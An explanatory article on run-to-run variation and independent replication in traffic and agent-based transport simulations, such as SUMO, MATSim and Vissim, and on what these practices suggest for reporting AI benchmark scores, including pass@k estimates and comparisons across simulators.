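# Run-to-run variation and independent replication: what transport modelling suggests for reporting AI evaluation results

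## Seeds, repeat runs and independent simulators: the basic ideas

A traffic simulation is a computer program that imitates how vehicles or travellers move through a road network. Engineers use it to test a new junction, lane closure or toll before introducing it. Most of these programs use random numbers, so two runs with otherwise identical inputs can end with queues of different lengths. Transport modellers therefore run a scenario several times with different random numbers and report the average and the spread. Sometimes they also rebuild the scenario in a simulator written by a different team, to check whether the conclusion depended on the software.

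Evaluations of AI systems have a similar problem. An evaluation scores a model on a set of questions or tasks, and the score changes when somebody repeats it. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems operate online business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on the same task twice and then 0.70. With only one run of each, either model could have ranked first by chance.

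Which of the two transport habits carries over to AI evaluation, and with what changes? Many road agencies require repeat runs, while comparing simulators is mainly a research practice. In the survey for the National Academies' *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025), 22 of the 49 US transport departments that responded said that every simulation result must rest on at least ten random seeds. The deliverables those departments require range from model files to calibration tables, but do not include a second simulator.

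### What a traffic simulation computes

A microsimulation moves each vehicle separately, usually in one-second steps. The analyst supplies a road network, with its lanes and signal timings, and the travel demand, often as a table of how many trips go from each origin to each destination. At each step, the program calculates what every vehicle does next. SUMO, an open-source simulator, has separate models for how drivers follow the car ahead, change lanes and behave at intersections. The program outputs travel times, delays, queue lengths and flows.

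Traffic microsimulations set many things at random. *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2019), the US Federal Highway Administration's guidelines on microsimulation, lists the type and order of vehicles arriving at the edge of the network, route choice, gap acceptance (how small a gap in other traffic a driver will move into) and aggressiveness in changing lanes. SUMO also multiplies the speed limit for each vehicle by a random factor, drawn once, and its default driving model then keeps adding small random variations in speed. *Simulation FAQs*, from California's road agency, Caltrans, explains that the random numbers are there because real drivers do not always make the same decision under the same conditions.

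A small random difference can have a large effect when traffic is heavy. PTV Group, which makes the widely used simulator Vissim, describes a saturated network in which a slight change in green time lets one fewer vehicle through per signal cycle. With a 90-second cycle, that would leave 40 extra vehicles waiting after an hour. Where the road has spare capacity, the same change has much less effect, because the leftover vehicle gets through on the next green light.

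Agent-based transport models work on a larger scale and are used for different questions. They simulate each traveller's daily plans and choices across a city or region. *An Overview of Agent-based Traffic Simulators* (Nguyen, Farrenkopf and colleagues, 2021) describes how the open-source framework MATSim does this. Each simulated person has a list of activities for the day, such as work and shopping, drawn from census and survey data, and several alternative plans with different routes, departure times and modes of travel. MATSim runs the chosen plans together on the network, scores each one with a utility function (a formula that adds up what the traveller gains and loses), and lets people revise their plans. The cycle repeats until the scores settle down, producing a simulated day in which travellers have adjusted to the congestion they cause one another.

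The important random draws here are the ones that determine travellers' choices. A simulated traveller is more likely to choose a plan with a higher score, but not certain to. *Variability in Transport Microsimulations Investigated With the Multi-Agent Transport Simulation MATSim* (2011) identifies the error terms of discrete choice models as one source of randomness. In such a model, the value of an option, such as taking the tram, is $U = V + \varepsilon$, where $V$ covers what the modeller can measure (time, fare) and $\varepsilon$ is a random term for everything else. A different draw of $\varepsilon$ can lead the same person to choose the car instead.

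### What a seed does

These programs compute their random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The traffic simulator SUMO uses the arbitrary seed 23423 unless the user changes it, according to its documentation page *Randomness*, so by default a scenario plays out identically every time. A repeat run executes the same setup again with fresh randomness, which in a traffic simulator means a new seed. Run-to-run variance is how much a result differs between repeat runs.

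Some simulators let the analyst control different sources of chance separately. *Random seeds in transport models* (Hayman, 2023) describes five seeds in the commercial package Aimsun Next: a master seed, and separate seeds for vehicle properties, path choice, public transport and traffic management, which includes random incidents. An analyst can hold the drivers fixed and vary only their routes to find out which source of chance produces the spread in results.

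Changing the seed does not automatically give good fresh randomness. MATSim's developers once reset their generator at every iteration to a base seed plus the iteration number. After several iterations, as they recount in MATSim's *Java-related information*, they noticed that the program never picked the first traveller for replanning, although the choice was supposed to be random. (Java's built-in generator tends to return very similar first numbers for neighbouring seeds, which is probably what went wrong.)

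### What an AI evaluation computes

An AI benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or task. A harness is the software that presents the items to the model, collects its answers and scores them. If the model has to act as an agent, for instance by repairing a program or booking a flight, it also needs a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easily confused with the evaluation harness. The grader determines whether an answer is correct. It may compare the answer with a key, run tests on code, or use another model to judge the answer. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

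In a simplified run on one item, the harness sends the task to the model, which writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software, which runs the model, picks one. A higher sampling temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature 0 the software is supposed to pick the most likely token every time. In an agent's run, the scaffold carries out any tool call in the text, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the agent stops. The grader then marks the item, and the harness averages the marks into a score.

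Randomness comes from more than the token draws. Tools may respond differently or at different speeds, and a language model used as a grader can change its verdict. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that runs differ even at temperature 0, because the serving software introduces small numerical differences. Such differences accumulate in long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* attributes its large swings to path dependence: what the agent does early on determines the situations it meets later, much as the missed green light does in a saturated network.

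An evaluator with several runs per task can report more than an average. Pass@1 is the probability that the system solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a task with $n$ runs, of which $s$ succeed, Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard estimates, which the evaluator then averages over all tasks:

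$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction in the first formula is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no success, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in 5 of 10 runs, those ten runs give a pass@1 of 0.5, a pass@3 of $1 - 10/120$, or about 0.92, and a pass^3 of $10/120$, or about 0.08.

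The gap is just as visible in practice. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, reports three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the scaffold Claude Code with tasks and settings held constant. Adding up its three difficulty levels, the agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once and 14 every time. For 33 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark, success depended on the run. (One of the three runs was there because it lay closest to the benchmark's main published result, so they are not quite a random sample.)

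A score also depends on which items the benchmark contains. Item variance is how much the score would change if the benchmark's makers had drawn other items of the same kind, and repeat runs on the same items cannot measure it. Repeat runs of a traffic simulation have a similar limit. A new seed changes the individual drivers but keeps the day's demand, weather and incidents the same, so it cannot show how results would vary between days. Wunderlich and colleagues treat the randomness of individual drivers as secondary to these differences between days.

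The two kinds of run line up like this:

| | Traffic simulation | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Road network, signal timings, travel demand | Items, instructions, any tools |
| What produces the behaviour | Models of driving or of travel choice | The AI model, inside a scaffold if it acts as an agent |
| Where chance enters | Arrivals, driver characteristics, gap acceptance, route and mode choice | Token draws, serving software, tools and their timing, sometimes the grader |
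| What a seed controls | Nearly all of the randomness | At most the token draws |
| Output | Travel times, delays, queues, flows | Score, such as pass@1 |
| What counts as an implementation | A particular simulator | A particular combination of harness, scaffold, serving software and grader |

### Three questions about the same result

When people ask whether a result is reproducible, they may mean any of three things.

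Whether the same seed gives the same output is a question about computing. SUMO's developers expect a given version with given inputs to produce the same results on Windows, Linux and Mac, and they list the known exceptions, including vehicle rerouting that runs on several processor threads at once. Repeatable output is useful for finding bugs and checking someone else's files, but it is no evidence that the run was typical, because a simulator with a fixed seed will also repeat a highly unusual morning every time.

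Repeat runs with different seeds measure run-to-run variance, or how much the output changes when only the seed changes. Low variance does not show that the output is correct. If the analyst has entered a signal timing wrongly, ten seeds will give ten results with the same mistake, and those results may agree very closely.

An independent replication tests whether another implementation gives a similar output. It means obtaining the result again with a separately built simulator or evaluation setup, preferably run by other people. Changing the seed doesn't test this, because every run of one simulator shares that simulator's assumptions about how people drive. The way an analyst draws the network also matters. Caltrans warns that two models of the same roads can look alike overall and still give drastically different numbers for a single stretch. Yet practitioners mostly trust the software.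 Wunderlich and colleagues assign the checking of simulation code to developers and other researchers, and their guidelines contain no procedure for it. In AI evaluation, Bjarnason and colleagues went part of the way towards independent replication by running their models in two separately developed scaffolds, so that a bug in one could not explain the variance they found.

The word "replication" makes these questions harder to keep apart. In transport manuals it means a repeat run, so an engineer who reports ten replications has run one model in one simulator with ten seeds. Scientists mean something far more demanding. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that address the same question with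 data of their own. It also warns that disciplines use the two words in contradictory ways. If an AI developer used "replication" in the transport sense and announced that a safety result had held up in ten replications, most scientists would think the claim was much stronger than it was.

Rebuilding a scenario in a second simulator fits neither of the Academies' definitions well, because the code is new but the traffic counts are usually the same. The same is true when a second team runs an AI benchmark in its own harness. The items are unchanged, so agreement between the two teams does not reduce the item variance.

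## Experiments that change only the seed in transport models

Researchers have measured run-to-run variance in transport models since the late 1990s, for areas ranging from a single freeway interchange to the whole of Switzerland. Totals for a city or region usually vary very little between runs, but results for one road, one small district or one congested hour can vary a great deal.

### Dallas, Portland and a Californian interchange

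Nagel's *Experiences with iterated traffic microsimulations in Dallas* describes a model of a five-by-five-mile area around a busy freeway junction, with about 300,000 morning trips. As in MATSim, the program repeated the morning so that the simulated drivers could find sensible routes, and after 14 iterations most of the jams had cleared. When Nagel then kept every driver's route and changed only the seed, traffic at 9:30 looked very different.

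*The dynamics of iterated transportation simulations*, by Nagel, Rickert and colleagues, reports that with one seed, vehicles could not leave a freeway fast enough, so they blocked it and the queue spread back through a large part of the network. With many other seeds, no such queue formed. The group repeated the test for Portland, Oregon, with a simpler simulator that treats each road as a queue. Variations this large did not occur at low demand and became more frequent as demand rose.

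Nagel warns that an average can mislead when the runs fall into two groups. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes in nine runs out of ten, and 60 minutes in the tenth because the freeway jams. The average is 24 minutes, which matches none of the runs and hides the one-in-ten chance of an hour-long trip. An analyst who made only five runs would have a 59% chance of never seeing the jam.

Runs can differ widely without any such split. The Federal Highway Administration's *Guidelines for Applying Traffic Microsimulation Modeling Software* (2004) include a graph of six runs of a model of the I-580/I-680 freeway interchange. All six started at an average speed of about 60 miles per hour. A little over an hour later, traffic had slowed to 20 miles per hour in one run and 26 in another, a gap equal to 25% of the mean speed then. The gap had been nearly as wide for most of the period, but it was a smaller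 share of the mean while traffic was faster. The agency adds that running the simulation longer does not narrow the gap, probably because each run carries its queue forward from one minute to the next, so the extra minutes are not independent evidence.

### Finer results vary more

In *Systematic investigation of variability due to random simulation error* (2003), Castiglione, Freedman and Bradley studied how many runs it takes to reach a stable average. Their San Francisco model simulates people's choices about car ownership, daily activities, destinations and means of travel. They ran it 100 times and tracked how quickly the running average approached the average of all 100 runs. A fairly small number of runs was enough, even for single zones, as Ziems (2010) recounts in *An Assessment of Stochastic Variability and Convergence Characteristics in Travel Microsimulation Models*. But a single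 run could be 10 to 25% away from the 100-run average, and results for zones varied more between runs than results for neighbourhoods or the county. Zhou, Dorsman and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of common random numbers in activity-based travel demand modeling*, add that the variation becomes a problem where travellers have many options or some options are very rare.

SACOG, the planning agency for the Sacramento region, tested its model with ten seeds. Its *User Guide and Model Documentation for SACSIM19* (2020) gives the results at four scales. Each percentage below is the largest difference between any single run and the ten-run average.

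| Area | Vehicle miles: largest departure | Transit trips: average number | Transit trips: largest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 0.06% | 103,943 | 0.9% |
| Largest district | 0.3% | 8,892 | 3.4% |
| Median district | 1.0% | 45 | 77% |
| Smallest district | 2.0% | 14 | 61% |

SACOG puts the large percentages down to the small number of trips, and simple arithmetic supports this. If $N$ trips arise from many independent decisions, each unlikely to produce a trip, their number has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}$. As a share of the average, that is

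$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This share, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is called the coefficient of variation. It is 0.3% for the region's transit trips, 15% for the median district and 27% for the smallest. Chance decisions largely cancel out when there are many of them. The formula does not explain everything in the table, though. One run gave the median district about 10 transit trips instead of 45, which would almost never happen if trips were independent. Some of the trips probably rise and fall together, as the two legs of a return journey do.

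SACOG concludes that one run is enough for regional estimates and that most outputs settle within five runs. That advice is reasonable for this model, but it is not reliable for planning a bus route through the median district.

*Diary matching and the spatial distribution of synthetic travel demand* (Dib and Balac, November 2026) shows the same pattern in more detail for Switzerland. The experiment used eqasim, software that prepares simulated populations for MATSim and other simulators. Eqasim gives each simulated resident the complete travel diary of a similar person from a survey, choosing at random when several diaries are suitable. Dib and Balac repeated this draw with 20 seeds for 850,663 simulated residents, using three matching methods, and measured seven outcomes, including shopping visits and daily distance. The coefficients of variation were 0.09 to 0.45% for the country, 0.27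 to 3.04% for the cantons of Zürich and Geneva, and 0.79 to 5.22% for people living within two kilometres of either city's main station.

Distances in the city centres varied more between seeds than the number of visits did. With one method, the average resident of central Zürich travelled between 0.87 and 1.16 kilometres a day to destinations outside the main categories, a span of 28.7% of the mean. The largest span for the number of visits was 10.6%. One long trip can noticeably change an average distance, but it counts the same as a short trip in the number of visits.

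Results also vary more when they are broken down by time. Horni, Charypar and Axhausen (2011), in *Variability in Transport Microsimulations Investigated for MATSim*, ran a Zurich model of almost 68,000 car travellers ten times, changing the seeds for departure times, routes and destinations together. The average score of the travellers' daily plans varied by only 0.127%, while hourly traffic on individual roads varied substantially. Zhou and colleagues, in their review of the MATSim work, report that daily volumes were fairly stable but hourly volumes were not. In a MATSim model of Hanover, travel times varied little for the city as a whole and more for districts and individual travellers. An older model, Ramblas, had shown negligible variation, but only in regional totals, and Bekhor, Kheifits and Sorani (2014), in *Stability analysis of activity-based models*, consider that unsurprising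 at such a coarse level.

Some of the variation in Zurich came from the simulation method. About 40% of the travellers were still trying something new in each MATSim iteration, so the traffic in any single iteration had not settled. When Horni and colleagues averaged each road's traffic over the last five of about 100 iterations, the variation between runs fell by at least half. Averaging five independent numbers would reduce it by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so much of the variation was probably noise between iterations.

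*Mesoscopic Simulation of Multi-Modal Urban Traffic* (Paulsen, 2020) summarises an experiment that ran a MATSim model of Santiago de Chile with 100 seeds. In this model, by contrast, the differences between seeds were much larger than those between the last two iterations. Averaging late iterations would therefore have done little, and only new seeds could reveal the spread. The two findings are consistent if far fewer of the Santiago travellers were still changing their plans at the end. Traffic on most roads in Santiago varied little between seeds, but on some roads an occasional seed gave a seriously different figure, which anyone who had run only that seed could not have noticed.

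### Variation grows near capacity

Ziems tested the effect of congestion directly, using TRANSIMS, the system behind the Dallas work, to simulate two stretches of freeway in Phoenix, Arizona. She made 20 runs with congestion and 20 without, and within each set she changed only the seed that affects route choice. Simulated drivers could misjudge the cost of a route by up to 10% either way. Two runs with the same seed gave identical results, so the differences within each set came from the seed.

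Without congestion, the number of vehicles varied by 2% on both freeways. With congestion, it varied by 14% on US 60 and 20% on State Route 51. The total time vehicles spent on the road varied far more, with coefficients of variation of 46% and 65%, and on US 60 it ranged from 288 to 1,663 hours. But over the whole study area, which contained both freeways, the congested runs varied by only 2 to 4%.

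The contrast is probably larger than a planner would normally see. The uncongested roads were nearly empty. On US 60, Ziems counted about 1,700 vehicles entering the road's segments in an hour, compared with roughly 61,600 in the congested runs. Her network also still contained small errors that caused large bottlenecks, and around 15% of households were still getting new routes in each iteration when she judged it stable. But the direction of the difference agrees with the results from Dallas and Portland, and with a TRANSIMS test in Chittenden County, Vermont, which Ziems describes. Congestion in that test was light or absent, and five seeds produced very little variation on ten roads.

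Nagel and colleagues attribute the effect to the dependence between roads. When an ordinary fluctuation fills one road, the vehicles behind cannot enter it, so their own road fills in turn. This is a better explanation than Ziems's, which attributes the effect to the number of drivers, each of whom adds random decisions. The number of drivers cannot be the whole explanation, because independent decisions tend to cancel out as their number grows.

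The missed green light showed that even a single queue is sensitive near capacity, and a formula shows how steeply the effect grows. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average number of vehicles waiting or being served is

$$L = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the arrival rate as a share of capacity. If $\rho$ rises from 0.50 to 0.55, $L$ goes from 1 to about 1.2. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, $L$ goes from 9 to 19. This also helps to explain why the hours in Phoenix varied more than the number of vehicles. Capacity limits how many vehicles can pass, but not how long they wait.

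Getting a stable average for a congested road can therefore take a lot of computing time. Ziems estimated that it would take 98 runs to bring the average vehicle-hours on US 60 within 10% of the model's true mean, and 194 runs for State Route 51. Each run took about seven hours, so 194 runs would take one computer nearly two months. By the same calculation, one run was enough for the study area as a whole, which includes both freeways, so a stable total does not mean that the individual roads are stable.

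### Which randomness to change

A small spread between seeds may only mean that the analyst kept most sources of randomness fixed. Ziems varied the random draws for route choice but not those for driving behaviour. Dib and Balac redrew the diaries but kept the same simulated population, and they warn that generating a new population could add further variation.

The separate seeds in Aimsun Next make this choice explicit, but demand and departure times always depend on the master seed, as Hayman explains. An analyst who wants to hold them fixed must therefore keep that seed and change only the others.

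The master seed also controls the random rounding of travel demand, which is often given in fractions, such as 2.4 trips between two zones. Hayman compared a model with fractional demand and random arrival times to one with whole-number demand and evenly spaced arrivals. Traffic flows varied much less in the second model, which Hayman attributes to the whole numbers. The arrival pattern also changed, so rounding may not account for all of the drop, but some apparently unpredictable traffic can come from how an analyst prepared the demand table.

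Setting the spread of a random input to zero removes that source of variation between seeds, but it also changes the model. If every driver has the same desired speed, for example, the model no longer represents differences in desired speed between drivers within a run.

Zhou and colleagues divide the randomness further, giving each simulated traveller and each trip its own seed so that the same person faces the same draws before and after a policy change. In a model of the Rotterdam–The Hague region, this method sometimes cut the number of runs needed to compare two scenarios by a factor of 100.

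Different seeds also have to produce clearly different draws. The fault that kept MATSim from ever selecting its first traveller for a new plan came from resetting the seed at every iteration, which the developers did so that they could restart a simulation from any point. When they plotted the draws, they found that the first number after each reset stayed within a narrow range, while the second was much better spread. They fixed the problem by discarding the first number drawn after setting a seed. Analysts who use 1, 2, 3 and so on as seeds for their repeat runs could have the same problem if their software uses a similar generator. They can easily check by listing the first few draws from each seed.

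### Real days and wrong models

Real traffic varies more from day to day than simulated traffic does when only the seed changes. Permanent counters on main roads in three North American cities recorded peak-hour volumes with a coefficient of variation of about 8.4% across ordinary weekdays. In the simulator Vissim, changing only the seed produced a coefficient of about 3.5%.

Whether demand varies affects the average delay as well as its spread. Vissim runs that varied only the seed put the mean delay at an intersection up to 13% lower than runs in which demand varied as much as it did in traffic counts. They also predicted far fewer peak hours with unacceptable delays. Varying demand raises the average because busy days lengthen queues more than quiet days shorten them. In the textbook queue, the average is 9 vehicles if every day runs at 90% of capacity, but about 12 if half the days run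 at 85% and half at 95%.

Horni and colleagues found substantial variation in Swiss traffic counts too, and it was always larger over a whole year than within a single month. In winter, for example, ski resorts fill up and the Alpine passes are closed. Horni and colleagues conclude that if real travel varies a lot for reasons that a model leaves out, low variation between seeds is a weakness of the model, even though it means the model needs only a few runs. Low variation is desirable only if the analyst has included the real variation as an input, for instance by using different plans for different days.

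They illustrated the point with an invented town of 1,000 people over five working days. In the first version, fewer people worked towards the end of the week and everyone who worked on Friday left early. In the second, the same average habits applied every day. Hourly arrivals and departures had similar averages in both but varied much more in the first. Their later paper, *Variability in Transport Microsimulations Investigated With the Multi-Agent Transport Simulation MATSim*, argues more broadly that large models of a typical day do not properly capture variation over time.

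None of these experiments can show whether the model is right. When Nagel compared the Dallas simulation with traffic counts from 1996, the simulation had too little north–south traffic. Its road network included the northern part of a freeway, but its table of trips dated from before that part opened and people adjusted their travel to it. The simulation also sent too many drivers through sharp turns and along minor roads, probably because its route planner used only travel time to choose routes.

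The Swiss experiment shows that changing only the seed in one model can understate the uncertainty in its results. With eqasim's standard matching method, 20 seeds gave average daily distances of between 13.1 and 13.8 kilometres for central Geneva's residents. With Dib and Balac's new method, 20 seeds gave between 15.0 and 16.1. The ranges do not overlap, so an analyst who had only the first would have thought 15 kilometres very unlikely. It is unknown which method is more accurate for central Geneva, because there are no real travel records for the simulated residents to compare with.

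## Comparisons between independent traffic simulators

The two ranges for central Geneva came from two methods of matching diaries, and running more seeds with either method would not have revealed the other range. Rebuilding a scenario in a second simulator extends the comparison from one method to the whole program, including any coding errors that affect every run of the first simulator. A separate team is unlikely to make exactly the same errors, so a disagreement between the two programs can expose them.

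The same kind of comparison can also reveal reporting errors. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, Axelrod (2003) describes how he and two colleagues rebuilt eight well-known models, including Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation. Some published descriptions did not specify the order in which to update the simulated people. In one article, the stated rule for ending a run differed from the rule in the program. The subtlest problem was that two computers could give different results when testing whether 9/3 exactly equals 2 + 1. None of these problems made a major difference to the published conclusions. But Axelrod's group had chosen the models partly for their simplicity, and traffic simulators are much larger programs.

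### Three standards of agreement

How close do two sets of results have to be before they count as agreeing? Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, distinguish three standards:

- Numerical identity means that the two models give exactly the same numbers. The group does not expect this of any model with random elements, and Axelrod adds that it requires the same random number generator and the same seeds.
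- Distributional equivalence means that the models "produce distributions of results that cannot be distinguished statistically".
- Relational equivalence means that they show "the same internal relationship among their results", for example that some quantity falls as the population grows.

Two traffic simulators would meet the relational standard if both showed that a bus lane shortens bus journeys. They would meet the distributional standard only if their journey times over many random seeds also had about the same average and spread.

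The group worked out these standards while using Sugarscape, a larger simulation of an artificial society, to rebuild Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. In Axelrod's model, villages on a grid copy traits from their neighbours until no more copying is possible, and the output is the number of distinct cultural regions left. The two programs gave statistically indistinguishable results in 11 of 12 settings. In the twelfth, a grid of 20 by 20 villages, the original averaged 16.25 regions and the Sugarscape version averaged 9.23.

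The cause was how each program chose which village acted next, a difference the group had noticed but judged too small to matter. Axelrod's program picked a village at random every time, so some villages acted several times before others had acted once. Sugarscape went through all the villages in random order before starting again. When Axtell changed this rule to match the original, the Sugarscape average rose to 14.8 and the two versions became statistically indistinguishable. The programs had met the relational standard even before this change, since both left fewer regions on the 20-by-20 grid than on a 10-by-10 one, the original model's most surprising result.

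Whether two distributions "cannot be distinguished" also depends on the number of runs. In one of the 11 settings that passed, the averages over ten runs of each program were 3.2 and 5.3 regions, the second two-thirds higher than the first. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, goes from −0.8 to 5.0, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a very large one. With 40 runs each and the same averages and spreads, the two programs would have failed the test.

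Axtell and colleagues recognised that this rewards researchers for making few runs. They proposed reversing the test, so that the researcher first chooses a tolerance, such as 10%, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference. This means the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the tolerance. Making too few runs widens the interval, so equivalence becomes harder to claim.

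### CityFlow against SUMO

*Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) compared SUMO with CityFlow, a simulator that its developers reported to be more than 20 times faster. Researchers use both to train traffic-signal controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. If the two simulators produce different traffic, a controller trained in one may work poorly in the other.

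Chen's group ran two experiments. Each covered 300 combinations, or cells, of five car-following settings, six types of driver, five levels of willingness to move into a small gap, and two road networks, with nine runs in each cell. Both simulators had the same vehicles, routes and fixed signal timings. The group calculated eight measures of the difference between the simulators' results. Six were root mean squared errors for travel time, waiting time, vehicles per lane, queued vehicles per lane, speed and acceleration. The other two were Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, for the spread of vehicles and of queued vehicles over the network.

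All eight measures were significantly greater than zero in every cell, and the group concluded that the simulators are not distributionally equivalent. The travel-time gap was larger under congestion. At the regression's baseline settings, it was about 1,719 on a congested grid and 828 on an uncongested one, presumably in seconds. The gaps in speed and acceleration were instead larger on the uncongested grid. This may be because cars stuck in a queue have a speed of zero in both simulators.

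The significance tests show less than they seem to. If vehicle $i$ takes $x_i$ seconds in one simulator and $y_i$ in the other, the root mean squared error over $n$ vehicles is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

This measure is never negative, and it is zero only if every vehicle takes exactly the same time in both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also zero only for identical distributions. Testing these measures against zero therefore tests for numerical identity, not distributional equivalence, and two runs of SUMO with different seeds would also fail.

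A fairer yardstick is the gap between two runs of the same simulator. Suppose a vehicle's average travel time differs by $\delta$ between simulators A and B, and its travel time varies between seeds with variance $\sigma_A^2$ in one and $\sigma_B^2$ in the other. For independent runs, the expected squared gap between the simulators is

$$E\left[(X_A - X_B)^2\right] = \delta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

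The expected squared gap is $2\sigma_A^2$ between two runs of A and $2\sigma_B^2$ between two runs of B. Subtracting the average of these from the expected squared gap between a run of A and a run of B leaves $\delta^2$, the part that the seeds do not explain. If both standard deviations are 60 seconds, two runs of one simulator typically differ by about 85 seconds. A typical gap of 90 seconds between the simulators would then imply a real difference of 30 seconds, because $90^2 - 2 \times 60^2 = 30^2$.

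Without that comparison, even the differences between cells are hard to interpret. Congestion makes travel times vary more between seeds, as the Dallas and Phoenix experiments showed, so the travel-time gap could widen under congestion even if the two simulators agreed on average. Wagner's car-following model raised the travel-time gap on the congested grid by 547, but the model combines two driving rules at random, so it may just have added noise. Chen and colleagues list randomness among the factors they did not control.

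They may still be right that the simulators differ. The typical gap of 1,719 seconds, nearly half an hour, is a lot to attribute to seeds. One plausible cause is that vehicles in SUMO change lanes to overtake, while those in CityFlow change lanes only to follow their route. Car-following is a less likely cause under the default settings, because replacing CityFlow's rule with a copy of SUMO's generally made no significant difference. Nine runs per cell with different seeds would be enough to calculate the gap within each simulator and find out how much of the difference between them is real.

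### One downtown in three simulators

Saroj, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison for Consistent Scenario Development Using Microscopic Simulation Software*, built a model of downtown Chattanooga, Tennessee, in Vissim, SUMO and Aimsun. They used the same road network, traffic counts, turning percentages, signal timings and speed limits in all three. They did not tune driver settings, such as how hard a car accelerates. They then simulated three hours of evening traffic at the observed demand and at 25% below and above it.

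Network-wide averages over ten seeds agreed between the simulators at low and normal demand, but energy consumption differed at high demand. Speeds and travel times of individual vehicles showed a similar pattern, with many more slow vehicles in Vissim than in the other two simulators at high demand. However, this vehicle-level comparison used only one run of each simulator, and single runs are least reliable near capacity, so the choice of seed could explain part of the difference.

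Acceleration, and with it fuel use, differed clearly between the three simulators even at normal demand. A few vehicles in Aimsun accelerated at more than 24.7 feet per second squared, enough to take a car from 0 to 60 miles per hour in under four seconds. An engineer could have used any of the three to estimate travel times at normal demand, but would have got a different fuel consumption estimate from each.

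In an earlier comparison by Maciejewski, summarised by Saroj and colleagues, three simulators met the relational standard but not the distributional one. Given the same traffic volumes on a Polish network with six signalised intersections, SUMO had 20 to 25% more vehicles on the road at once than Vissim or TRANSIMS. When Maciejewski increased the traffic, however, congestion began and spread in the same places in all three. Agreement on the location of congestion is enough for a planner to choose which junction to widen, but not to predict how long the queue will be.

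Differences can also come from how researchers measure the results. Anyin, Wittenberg and Pannek (2025), in *Quantitative Methodology for Comparing Microscopic Traffic Simulators*, tested Vissim, SUMO and MATSim on a three-kilometre route over a New York bridge. They gave all three equivalent road networks and adjusted the traffic volumes to match local data. Simulated travel times differed from real ones by an average of 2.4 in Vissim, 6.9 in SUMO and 21.0 in MATSim, though the paper does not state the unit.

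The MATSim figure is hard to compare with the others. For Vissim and SUMO, the group timed vehicles along the route. For MATSim, it divided the total distance travelled in the simulation by the total hours travelled, and applied the resulting average speed to three kilometres. This gave 16 to 20 minutes, while Google Maps gave 8 or 13 depending on the time of day. The group attributes the difference to MATSim's simplified treatment of congestion, in which vehicles hardly delay one another, but that should make the simulated trips too fast rather than too slow.

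The paper also names SUMO as the best match to real travel times in its discussion but Vissim in its conclusion. The figures support Vissim. The 50 repeat runs reported as a test of "consistency" measured computing time and memory use, not traffic, so they cannot show whether the travel-time differences are larger than the variation between seeds.

### One fare increase, two forecasts

Zwick, Wilkes and colleagues (2022), in *Mode choice and ride-pooling simulation*, compared two agent-based transport models of Hamburg to estimate how many people would use a ride-pooling service, in which passengers going in similar directions share a small vehicle. One model combined mobiTopp, which simulates people's daily choices, with FleetPy, which dispatches the vehicles. The other was MATSim.

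Both models used the same residents, daily plans and streets, and a fleet of 200 vehicles. They also used the same formula for choosing a means of transport, based on a survey of more than 12,000 people. They differed in how they routed cars and dispatched the shared vehicles. In mobiTopp, people chose their transport once, as the day went on, while in MATSim they revised their plans over many repetitions of the day. The group ran each model with a fare of €2 plus €0.50 per kilometre, and again with €2 plus €1 per kilometre.

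| | mobiTopp and FleetPy | MATSim |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by car, either fare | 23.5% | 25.9% |
| Pooled rides, lower fare | 4,065 | 6,695 |
| Pooled rides, higher fare | 3,341 | 4,327 |
| Change in rides | −18% | −35% |
| Average direct distance, lower fare | 4.7 km | 8.3 km |
| Distance driven by the fleet, lower fare | 24,251 km | 54,326 km |

Zwick and colleagues judge the results comparable overall. That is fair for the main means of transport, whose shares differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, but too generous for the new service, which had 65% more rides in MATSim. They don't report how much results varied between seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rides. By the square-root rule for counts, 4,065 rides should vary by only about 64 between runs, far less than the gap of 2,630.

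Both models predict that a higher fare would lead to fewer rides, shorter trips and shorter waits. But an operator also needs to know how many rides would be lost, because that affects revenue. If passengers pay by direct distance, the first model predicts that the higher fare would raise revenue by about 21%, while MATSim predicts only 4%.

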